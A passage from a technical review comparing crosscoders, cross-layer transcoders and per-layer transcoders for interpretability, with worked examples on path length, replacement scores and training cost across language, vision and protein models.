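which is 1 when a feature uses a single layer and 8 when it uses all of them equally. In one version, $v_{\ell}$ is the decoder norm at layer $\ell$. In the other, the researchers set the crosscoder's input from layer $\ell$ to zero, and $v_{\ell}$ is the average relative change in the feature's activation. The average score was above 7 for decoder norms but only about 2 for the effect of removing inputs.

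Suppose removing layer 12 changes a feature's activation by 80%, and removing any one of the other seven changes it by 10%. The score is $(0.8 + 7 \times 0.1)/0.8$, or about 1.9. A score near 2 can therefore mean that a feature depends almost entirely on one layer.

Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn features that span layers. This goes further than their measurement supports, because removing inputs shows which layers a feature reads from, while the decoder norms show which layers it writes to. If Copenhagen is present at all eight layers, a crosscoder can detect it at one and still reconstruct it at the others. In a weakly causal crosscoder, every feature that activates at all has an input score of exactly 1 by design, yet such a feature can replace a long chain of copies. The low score does show that a crosscoder's decoder norms reveal little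 about which layers determine whether a feature is active.

Their other tests are harder to dismiss. For each of six classification tasks, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the label, such as a text's topic or language. On the three larger models, the best crosscoder feature scored 13 to 18 points lower than the best SAE feature on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. On GPT-2 small, the best crosscoder feature scored slightly higher.

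The crosscoders also had larger reconstruction errors than the SAEs, about twice as large on Gemma 2 2B. Part of this gap is expected, because the crosscoder had to describe eight layers with 64 features, the same number an SAE used for one layer.

That limit can't explain the whole gap. Demou and colleagues also trained a modified crosscoder that builds every feature's vectors from a shared set of components, which links each feature's vectors across layers. With the same limit of 64 active features, this version had 25 to 50% less reconstruction error than the standard crosscoder and outscored the SAEs on the classification tasks. When they also hid 5% of the layer inputs at random during training, the features depended on about twice as many layers, but the classification scores fell by 4 to 9 points. All the main results come from one training run per model and method.

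They also gave the tokens that most strongly activated each feature to GPT-4o mini and asked whether the tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as being digits or punctuation. Of the 16,384 features in the standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, it classified 405 as clearly about meaning and 6,624 as clearly surface patterns. Demou and colleagues warn that GPT-4o mini does not always make this distinction reliably. The reported comparison is between kinds of crosscoder, so it doesn't show whether SAE features are more meaningful.

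Features that are easy to name may not explain how an MLP uses them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes an acausal crosscoder with 1,536 features, trained at 17 points in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. On average, the feature that contributed most to an MLP neuron's input supplied only about 30% of the total size of the contributions. When the researchers kept only that feature for each neuron in the second layer, they retained about 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. So most neurons were responding to several features together, and their nonlinear responses can't be worked out from each feature separately. Penalizing this mixing during training raised the retained performance to 63%.

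The same crosscoder represented some layers much better than others. On a scale where 1 means no loss of performance and 0 means performance as bad as removing the layer's MLP output, its reconstructions scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. An average over all layers can hide this difference, and a path traced through the last layer would rely on a poor approximation.

Crosscoders have nevertheless proved useful in a much larger model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features to study what determines when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, starts a new line in fixed-width text. They found ten features that respond to the number of characters so far in the line. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65.

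The researchers then tested the finding in the model itself by replacing activations at three neighbouring early layers with the average activations for other character counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, which supports the claim that the model uses the character count, even if the crosscoder makes errors. Dictionaries of different sizes also learned features for very similar ranges, although some divided a range further by line width.

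Several layers also build the representation of the character count together. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the count from the output of five attention heads in the first layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. With 11 heads from the first two layers, this rose to 0.97. The second-layer heads do a similar calculation but also use the first layer's estimate, so the layers partly work in parallel and partly refine an earlier result. But this happens in attention heads, so it isn't direct evidence that MLP neurons in different layers share features.

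The count also becomes more precise over the first few layers, so a given direction responds to a narrower range of counts. As with the BERT feature for "left", one crosscoder feature can't represent this narrowing. The crosscoder needs additional features for the sharper versions, so the graph can still contain several nodes for what a person would call one quantity. Even at a single layer, the ten features together trace a smooth curve that lies mostly in six dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues found the curve simpler to describe than the separate features. Merging features across layers doesn't reduce this fragmentation within a layer.

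## The cross-layer transcoder, March 2025: shorter paths and their cost

The crosscoder note of October 2024 included only early experiments with the strictly causal design, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that such a crosscoder, combined with interpretable attention layers, could form a "replacement model", a version of the language model that computes with features. Five months later, Ameisen and colleagues built a simpler one that replaced only the MLPs and kept the original attention layers. It became the basis of Anthropic's circuit tracing, which they developed on an 18-layer research model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

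Ameisen and colleagues chose features that write across layers because they suspected that several MLPs often work together on one step. They treat amplification as the extreme case of cross-layer superposition. The two mechanisms differ in whether the later layer responds to the earlier one, but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) handles both the same way, by letting one feature write everything that several MLPs write.

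### Encoder, decoders and loss

Each CLT feature belongs to the layer where it reads. The activations of the features at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}\big),$$

where $x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at the input to that layer's MLP. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then predicts the MLP's output $y^{\ell}$ from the features of this layer and every earlier one:

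$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ contains the vectors that layer-$k$ features write to layer $\ell$. The prediction for layer 7, for example, is the sum of the contributions from features at layers 1 to 7. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, layer 0, so its CLT covers 17 layers. A layer-1 feature has 17 decoder vectors and a layer-17 feature has one.

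Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and the constant $c$ controls how quickly the penalty levels off. Tanh is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small and approaches 1 as it grows. A strongly active feature therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the loss however strong it is, so the penalty approximates a count of active features. This also reduces the shrinkage caused by penalizing the sum of activations.

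As in the earlier comparison of the two norms, joining the decoder vectors favours merged features. Suppose the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 3 add a Copenhagen vector of length 1, 2 and 4 respectively. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need an active feature in each layer. If they used the same penalty with $c = 1$, the three features together would contribute

$$\tanh(1) + \tanh(2) + \tanh(4) \approx 0.76 + 0.96 + 1.00 = 2.72$$

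times $\lambda$. A single CLT feature can write all three vectors, which have a joined length of $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 16} \approx 4.6$. Its penalty is $\tanh(4.6)$, or about 1. Once this feature predicts what the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 write, separate copies in those layers would add to the penalty without reducing the error.

The merged feature's activation depends only on what the stream contains at layer 1. If layer 3 amplifies Copenhagen only when attention has brought in information from another word, a layer-1 feature can't predict this, and a separate layer-3 feature may still be useful. Merging therefore works best when the early activation reliably predicts what later layers write. In the trained CLT, some features write mainly to one or a few layers and others write strongly all the way to the last, but most fall in between.

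Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features on the 18-layer model. The largest used about 3 billion training tokens. It had an L0 of 88 across all layers, or about five active features per layer, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest CLT had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

On the 18-layer model, CLTs had a better balance of error and sparsity than PLTs. They also did better on two interpretability tests in which Ameisen and colleagues used Claude as the judge. In one, Claude saw the text that most strongly activated each of two features and had to decide which feature further examples belonged to. In the other, it saw two prompts that differed in one important respect and had to guess which had activated a given feature.

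### Running the replacement model

To run the replacement model, the researchers compute the features at each MLP's input and overwrite the MLP's output with the CLT's prediction. Attention runs as usual. The researchers trained the CLT only on activations from the original model, but after the first replacement it receives activations that contain its own errors, which can compound from layer to layer.

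The largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original model's most likely next token on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts at random from the Pile, a public text collection, excluding books. They kept only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude what they call "boring" tokens.

The original model was right on every prompt, so the replacement model was also right whenever the two matched. The filter removed easy tokens, on which the models would probably match more often, and tokens the original got wrong, on which they would probably match less often. The 50% figure therefore doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text. On the same test, CLTs matched the original more often than PLTs did.

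A replacement model that fails on half of these prompts is too inaccurate for tracing individual answers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a local version for each attribution graph, which holds attention patterns and normalization fixed and adds the CLT's errors back as error nodes.

### One edge for several layers

As the hop from layer 10 back to layer 1 showed, a CLT feature's edge adds up everything it writes before the target reads the stream. With attention included, the edge from a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ is

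$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t^{\top} M_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}.$$

The source writes the decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$ to the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The linear map $M_{\ell}$ carries a vector from the source's position just after the MLP at layer $\ell$ to where the target reads it.

Take the Copenhagen feature from the example above, with an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1, 2 and 4 in layers 1, 2 and 3. A Denmark feature at layer 4 and the same token position reads this direction with weight 1. Ignoring attention, the edge from Copenhagen to Denmark is

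$$1 \times (1 + 2 + 4) = 7.$$

With PLTs, the same total would arrive through three edges, one from each Copenhagen feature, and there would also be edges between the copies. The CLT has no edges between copies because it combines them into one feature. If the Denmark feature were at layer 3, the sum would stop at layer 2 and the edge weight would be 3, because a feature reads the stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it.

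Attention makes $M_{\ell}$ depend on where the source writes. Suppose the Denmark feature is at the final colon in "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", and the only route there from the Copenhagen position is a head in layer 3 that gives that position weight 0.5 and leaves the direction unchanged. This head can move what the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 wrote, but not what the MLP in layer 3 writes, because the head runs before that MLP. The edge is therefore $0.5 \times (1 + 2) = 1.5$.

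As with PLTs, the part of an edge that bypasses attention is the source's activation times a fixed weight. But a large weight isn't proof that two features work together. Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens and found that many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. They suspect these weights are side effects of superposition. A graph for one prompt leaves such pairs out because it includes only features active on that prompt.

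A single edge also doesn't show which layers contributed to it. An edge of 7 could come entirely from layer 3 or from several layers, but the separate terms of the sum show the breakdown. These terms reflect what the CLT writes at each layer, which may differ from what the original MLP computes from the same feature.

### Measuring path length

A graph usually has many routes from an input word to the output, so Ameisen and colleagues give each route a strength and measure how that strength divides among routes of different lengths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the sum of all edges into the same target:

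$$S_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{r} |A_{r \to t}|}.$$

The entry $S_{ts}$ is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$. The strength of a route is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying the matrix $S$ by itself adds up routes with two edges, and $S^n$ does the same for routes with $n$ edges. The influence of every node on every other is then

$$B = S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots = (I - S)^{-1} - I.$$

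Edges run only forwards, so long enough routes don't exist and the series ends. To measure path length, Ameisen and colleagues add up the influence that reaches the output $o$ from the token embeddings $e$ in at most $n$ edges:

$$P_n = \sum_{e} \sum_{i=0}^{n} (S^i)_{oe}.$$

If there are several candidate output tokens, they weight each by its probability. Let $P$ be the total over routes of all lengths. The average path length is then the number of edges weighted by the strength of the routes:

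$$\bar{n} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{n \geq 1} n\,(P_n - P_{n-1}).$$

The Copenhagen example shows what happens to this average when copies merge. Suppose the word's embedding contains a Copenhagen vector of length 1, and the PLT features in layers 1, 2 and 3 each write as much Copenhagen as they read, so they write 1, 2 and 4, as before. The Denmark feature at layer 4 reads the total of 8 and is the only input to the output node. All the nodes are at one token position, there are no errors, and attention plays no role.

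| Node | Input | Shares of its input |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, layer 1 | 1 | embedding 1 |
| Copenhagen, layer 2 | 2 | embedding 1/2, layer 1 1/2 |
| Copenhagen, layer 3 | 4 | embedding 1/4, layer 1 1/4, layer 2 1/2 |
| Denmark, layer 4 | 8 | embedding 1/8, layer 1 1/8, layer 2 1/4, layer 3 1/2 |
| Output | 8 | Denmark 1 |

Each route from the embedding to the output can include or skip each of the three Copenhagen features, which gives eight routes. With these numbers, every route has a strength of 1/8. For example, the route that includes all three features has five edges, and its strength is $1 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 1$. One route has two edges, three routes have three edges, three have four, and one has five, so the average is 3.5 edges.

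In the collapsed graph, a single Copenhagen feature reads at layer 1 and writes all 7 units. The Denmark feature still has an input of 8, with 1 from the embedding and 7 from Copenhagen. With the nodes in the order embedding, Copenhagen, Denmark, output, the matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac18 & \tfrac78 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-left entry of $S^2$ is 1/8, for the route that skips Copenhagen. The same entry of $S^3$ is 7/8, for the route through it. The cumulative influence in the two graphs is:

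| Edges at most | Three Copenhagen features | One Copenhagen feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The average falls from 3.5 to about 2.9. For a chain of seven copies that keeps doubling in the same way, the average would fall from 5.5 to just under 3. The longest route through all seven copies has nine edges, but the average is much lower because many routes skip some copies. A graph can therefore contain a long chain and still have a fairly short average path length.

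The language model, the Denmark feature's total input and the output are the same in both versions. The shorter average path gives a person fewer links to interpret, but it isn't evidence about whether the graph is accurate. The measure also ignores signs, so two strong edges that cancel each other both count as influence.

### Path lengths for the Copenhagen prompt

Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features to per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with 10 million features in total, both trained on the 18-layer model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a seven-link path of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduces to features at layer 1. More than one remains because writing across layers doesn't merge similar features that read from the same layer.

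In the simplified diagrams, the PLT graph has Copenhagen and Denmark features at seven layers between layers 1 and 10. The CLT graph has Copenhagen at layer 1 and Denmark at layer 8, followed by the output. The shorter path is easier to follow and less likely to break at a missing link, but it omits an exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the PLT graph shows.

The average path length is 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. Each number is an average over the paths in one graph, and both graphs are for the same capital-city analogy, evidently the Copenhagen prompt.

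The evidence that CLTs usually shorten paths comes from a separate comparison on 260 prompts, sampled and filtered like those for the next-token test. Ameisen and colleagues plot the average cumulative influence at each path length in unpruned graphs. More of the influence comes through short paths in CLT graphs than in graphs made from PLTs or from neurons with their weaker activations set to zero.

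They take this as evidence that several MLPs contribute to one computational step. The result does show that features from early layers can predict much of what later MLPs write. But it doesn't distinguish layers that amplify a feature from layers that each compute part of one, and early features could predict later outputs without causing them.

### Completeness and replacement scores

A short path is not very useful if most of the influence on the answer comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, each between 0 and 1.

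The completeness score measures how much of each node's direct input comes from features or token embeddings, with more weight on nodes that strongly influence the output. Let $I_t$ be the influence of node $t$ on the output, and $r_t$ the share of its input that comes from error nodes. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - r_t)}{\sum_t I_t},$$

where the sums cover feature nodes and the output itself. A feature with 20% of its input from errors still adds 80% of its weight to the score.

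The replacement score is stricter because it counts only complete routes from a token embedding to the output. It is the share of total route strength that starts at an embedding rather than at an error node, and it equals the total $P$ in the path-length formula.

The published scores for an example graph are:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
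| PLTs, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These also come from a single pair of graphs, for a different prompt than the one used to measure path lengths. The graphs' labels match a prompt from the researchers' test list, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The linked graphs use the default pruning.

The two dictionaries have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. Path length can explain most of this difference. If errors supply 20% of the input to every node, a route with $n$ edges keeps $0.8^n$ of its strength. In the example with seven doubling Copenhagen features, merging them into one raises the replacement score from 0.31 to 0.51, even though completeness stays at 0.80 and no individual node is better explained.

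The same calculation fits the published replacement scores well. About 2.2 steps at a completeness of 0.80 would give the CLT's score of 0.61, and about 4 steps at 0.78 would give the PLT's score of 0.37. With 4 steps and a completeness of 0.80, the PLT graph would still score only about 0.41. This estimate is rough because real errors are not spread evenly over a graph, but it suggests that the CLT's higher replacement score comes largely from its shorter paths and should not count as separate evidence that the CLT explains each step better.

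Ameisen and colleagues plot the scores of unpruned graphs, averaged over the 260 prompts, for dictionaries of several sizes. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change in method. Adding features also helped a great deal, but with diminishing returns.

The pruned graph that a person reads is usually less complete than these averages, because pruned nodes count as errors. In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym of the invented "International Advanced Security Group". Light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

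### Training cost

Per feature, a CLT has the same number of encoder parameters as a set of PLTs but many more decoder parameters. Ameisen and colleagues put the ratio at about half the number of layers. For the 17 layers in their CLT, and with the features spread evenly over them, the exact average is

$$\frac{17 + 16 + \cdots + 1}{17} = 9$$

decoder vectors per feature. With its encoder vector, an average CLT feature has 10 vectors, whereas a PLT feature has 2. A CLT with 10 million features therefore has about five times as many parameters as PLTs with 10 million features between them, and needs about five times as much compute to train on the same amount of text. The comparisons of path length and graph scores give both methods the same number of features, so they favour the CLT on cost.

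Ameisen and colleagues also report that, at equal training cost, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others, because a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. They conclude that CLTs are at least as cost-effective, and probably more so, but add that a group that finds PLTs cheaper or easier to build could still get interesting results from them.

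For the same training compute, a CLT has to be considerably smaller than a PLT. If both methods use the same number of training tokens, training 10 million PLT features takes as much compute as training 2 million CLT features. If the number of training steps grew in proportion to the number of features for both methods, the matching CLT would have about 4.5 million features, because halving the number of features would also halve the number of steps. Ameisen and colleagues increased steps slightly more slowly than features, so a fair comparison for a PLT with 10 million features is a CLT with between 2 million and 4.5 million features.

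For other researchers, Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training CLTs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The times are for one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, running at half its maximum speed:

| Model | CLT features | Training tokens | Arithmetic operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | about 3,844 |

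Almost all of this cost comes from the decoders. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. Using the rule of half the layer count, each feature has one encoder vector and about 13 decoder vectors, so the CLT has

$$14 \times 2{,}304 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 65 \text{ billion}$$

parameters, more than twenty times as many as the model it describes. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which gives about $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ and agrees with the published estimate. PLTs with the same total number of features would have a seventh of the parameters and need about 30 H100 hours. The CLT's cost is paid once, however, and researchers can then use the same CLT to trace any number of prompts.

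A CLT also requires more communication between chips than a PLT. Ameisen and colleagues divide the features among many chips. Each chip computes its own features' contribution to the prediction, and the chips then add these contributions together. A PLT's prediction covers one layer, while a CLT's covers all of them. In a model with L layers, the CLT therefore needs L times as much network traffic, although each chip does the same amount of arithmetic.

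As with weakly causal crosscoders, software that skips inactive features could avoid much of the decoder arithmetic. Only 88 of the 10 million features in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model are active on a typical token. Skipping the rest could reduce a CLT's total computation by a factor of up to half the layer count. Ameisen and colleagues did not use such software, so their equal-compute comparison leaves out a reduction that would help CLTs more than PLTs. However, their training method for JumpReLU also adjusts some inactive features, which the software would skip. They think this may not matter, but they did not test it.

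They also suggest replacing each feature's separate decoder vectors for later layers with linear maps that all features share, one for each pair of layers. In the Gemma 2 2B example, this would cut the CLT from about 65 billion parameters to about 11 billion. It would work only if features that point in similar directions also persist and drift in similar ways, since a shared map can't be adjusted for each feature separately.

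## Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders compared in other models

The case for CLTs consists of three claims, based so far mainly on one 18-layer research model: a CLT predicts the MLPs' outputs more accurately than PLTs do, puts fewer near-copies of a feature into a graph, and shortens the paths from input to output. Some of these claims can be true without the others. A CLT that merged features too readily would produce graphs with few nodes and short paths but predict the MLPs' outputs poorly.

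Researchers have since compared the two designs on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B, an image model and a protein model. All four comparisons measure some form of accuracy, but none includes a count of duplicate nodes or a path length in its main results.

### The joint replication on GPT-2 and Llama

In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a joint replication by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. The replication is only partly independent because Anthropic took part, but the models are public.

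The GPT-2 small comparison used per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) trained on 100 million tokens, with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The PLTs had a width of 131,072 features and the CLTs 32,768. In a 12-layer model, a CLT feature has one encoder vector and an average of 6.5 decoder vectors, while a PLT feature has one of each. A CLT with a quarter of the features therefore has about 94% as many parameters. Matching parameter counts is a fairer way to compare the resources the two designs need than giving them the same number of features.

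They then plotted the replacement score on 260 prompts against L0. CLTs generally scored higher, at least when a few hundred or fewer features were active per token, though PLTs were "not dramatically worse". They reported the results as curves and gave no single figure for the gap. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters.

As with the 18-layer model, a higher replacement score can come from shorter paths instead of better reconstruction. The replication also has two cases where the score did not track other measures of accuracy. The first involves skip transcoders, which are PLTs with an added linear map from the MLP's input to its output that is exempt from the sparsity penalty. On GPT-2 small, they had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0, but their replacement scores were generally no better. In the second, the researchers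 fine-tuned a skip transcoder so that the model with all its MLPs replaced would imitate the original's predictions. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The CLTs' advantage could also come from having fewer duplicates. At a fixed L0, a dictionary without duplicates can use more of its active features for other concepts. The result is therefore indirect evidence for all three claims, but it can't show how much each contributes.

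Anyone can now run a more direct test. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released circuit-tracer, an open library that computes attribution graphs. It first supported only PLTs and later added CLTs. The listing for PyPI's *circuit-tracer* package, on the public index of Python software, includes ready-made dictionaries for these models:

| Model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
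| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | 524,000 features |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | no |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes | no |
| GPT-OSS 20B | no | yes |

The listing includes no performance figures, but a researcher could use it to trace the Copenhagen prompt on Gemma 2 2B with both designs and compare the graphs. The library offers only PLTs for Gemma 3, including some from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, so anyone tracing those models with ready-made dictionaries has to use the per-layer design.

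### An image model with almost no difference

The advantage largely disappears in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026), which studies CLIP. CLIP matches images to text and can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of possible classes. Its image encoder is a transformer that cuts the picture into patches and treats each one as a token. An extra summary token collects information from the patches, and its final vector represents the whole image.

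The comparison used a 12-layer version called ViT-B/32. In each layer, the CLT had 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and at most 128 of them could be active per token. The PLTs followed the same sparsity rule. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers, let the errors accumulate, and measured how often the model still classified images correctly. These are the percentages for three image collections:

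| Images | Original model | Summary token replaced: PLT | Summary token replaced: CLT | All tokens replaced: PLT | All tokens replaced: CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.40 | 61.74 | 53.89 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 | 39.54 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.46 | 80.86 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

Replacing the MLPs only for the summary token is an easy test because the original MLPs still process every patch, and attention carries their results to the summary token. Both designs stay within half a point of the original model. Replacing the MLPs for every token is a much harder test, and the PLTs are ahead by 0.4 to 2.8 points. When only the last five layers were replaced for every token, the CLTs were ahead by 0.1 to 1 point. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the designs behave very similarly. If the PLTs were as wide as the CLT, the CLT had nearly four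 times as many parameters, and equal performance would favour the PLTs because they are smaller.

Another of their measurements may explain why the CLT gains so little. In ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP with smaller patches, they calculated how much of each predicted MLP output came from each layer's features. Most of the prediction came from features in the same layer for patches, but from features spread over many earlier layers for the summary token. Cross-layer decoder vectors can't add much where early features are of little help in predicting later MLP outputs. This fits the table, where CLTs are slightly ahead on the summary token and behind once patches are included, though the two results come from different versions of the model.

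Chatzoudis and colleagues kept the CLT because it provides this breakdown by layer, which a PLT can't. To test the breakdown, they removed parts of the CLT's prediction for the last MLP. On ImageNet-100, keeping only the four highest-scoring source layers left accuracy at 80.6%, about the same as with all of them, while removing just the highest-scoring layer lowered it to 74.9%. On CIFAR-100, the same two changes lowered accuracy by similar amounts, from 61.3% to 60.0% and 59.7% respectively. The scores therefore identify the layers that matter to the CLT's prediction more clearly on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-100.

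### A protein model with a large difference

*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) reports the largest advantage for CLTs. The study used the smallest version of ESM2, a six-layer transformer with 8 million parameters that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. The CLT seems to have had about 19,000 features in total, since the paper states that 150 features are about 0.8% of it. The PLTs had the same training settings and the same limit on active features per layer.

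Tsui and colleagues tested the transcoders on two tasks. One was to identify a protein's family, scored by F1 from 0 to 1. The other was to predict how mutations change a protein's function, scored by the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings. For each task, they trained a small classifier or predictor on the last MLP's output, then replaced that output with the transcoders' reconstruction of it.

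| Task | Original model | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein family | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Effect of mutations | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The CLT thus recovers 89% of the original performance on protein families and 82% on mutations, while the PLTs recover 54% and 76%. The gap on mutations is small compared with the variation among the 12 datasets, where each method's scores have a standard deviation of nearly 0.2. The gap on protein families is much larger. The PLTs' scores there also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.34, so they probably did well on some families and very badly on others.

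The test favors CLTs because it uses only the last MLP's output. If $k$ features can be active in each of the six layers, both designs can have up to $6k$ active features in total, but the PLT has to predict the last output from the last layer's $k$ features, while the CLT can use all $6k$. The CLT also has 2.25 times as many parameters as a PLT with the same number of features.

Tsui and colleagues also kept every attention output at its original value, because performance dropped substantially when errors could pass through attention. The figure of 82 to 89% would therefore be lower for a replacement model that had to compute its own attention outputs.

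They also searched for small circuits that could do each task. For protein families, the CLT's circuits reached an F1 of 0.73 with an average of 150 features, while the PLTs' circuits reached 0.49. A small part of the CLT is therefore enough for much of the task, but some of those 150 features could still be near-copies, so the result doesn't show that the circuits contain fewer duplicates.

### Duplicates that nobody counted

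Near-copies do appear in PLT graphs for other kinds of model. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that reads images and text, using PLTs with about 164,000 features per layer. They report "many near-duplicate visual features" in their graphs and suggest a cross-layer design as a remedy, but they give no count and don't say whether the duplicates come from different layers. This matters because two similar features that read from the same layer, like the semicolon features in GPT-2 small, would both remain in a CLT.

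Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) give a more specific example in *DifFRACT*. They traced FLUX.1, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in several steps. The model has separate streams for text and image, and they used one PLT per stream in each of its first 16 blocks. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", they found a text feature in layer 11 that is active on the words "baseball bat". Its graph contains four more features, from layers 7 to 9, that are active on the same words.

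This resembles the chain of Copenhagen features, but features that respond to the same words can write different things. Suppressing all five features usually changed or removed the bat, but because Mazur and colleagues suppressed them together, the experiment doesn't show whether the earlier four repeat the layer 11 feature or do something different. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues trained a CLT, so it is unclear how many of these nodes a CLT would merge.

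Other papers treat the reduction in duplicates as settled. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) write in *CLT-Forge* that CLTs reduce redundancy and give much more compact graphs, citing the joint replication. But the replication compares the designs on replacement scores, reconstruction error and L0, not duplicates. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) write in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* that CLTs significantly simplify feature graphs, citing Ameisen and colleagues and the circuit-tracer library.

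Of the three claims, only greater accuracy has been tested directly outside Anthropic, and the results were mixed. The evidence on duplicates comes from unsystematic observations of PLT graphs, and the only evidence on path length is what replacement scores imply. To test both on Gemma 2 2B, researchers could build graphs with each design for the same prompts, match them on completeness, and apply Ameisen and colleagues' path-length formula. Duplicates would be harder to count because the result depends on the rule for deciding which features are similar, as it did when researchers compared SAE features across layers.

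### Why many groups still use per-layer transcoders

Yang and colleagues say only that they follow the original formulation by Dunefsky and colleagues. Mazur and colleagues compare their transcoders with SAEs and don't discuss CLTs as an alternative. The extra compute that CLTs require would have been a good reason to use per-layer transcoders in both cases.

Training the PLTs for Gemma 3 4B took about 60 hours on eight H100 chips, or 480 H100 hours. Because the model has 34 layers, a CLT feature would have an average of 18.5 vectors, compared with two for a PLT feature. A CLT with the same number of features would therefore have about 264 billion parameters, and training it on the same data at the same efficiency would take about 4,400 H100 hours.

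Mazur and colleagues left out the last 38 blocks of FLUX.1 because they lacked the compute for 38 more transcoders. Replacing their 32 PLTs with one CLT per stream, while keeping the same number of features, would have added as many parameters as another 120 PLTs.

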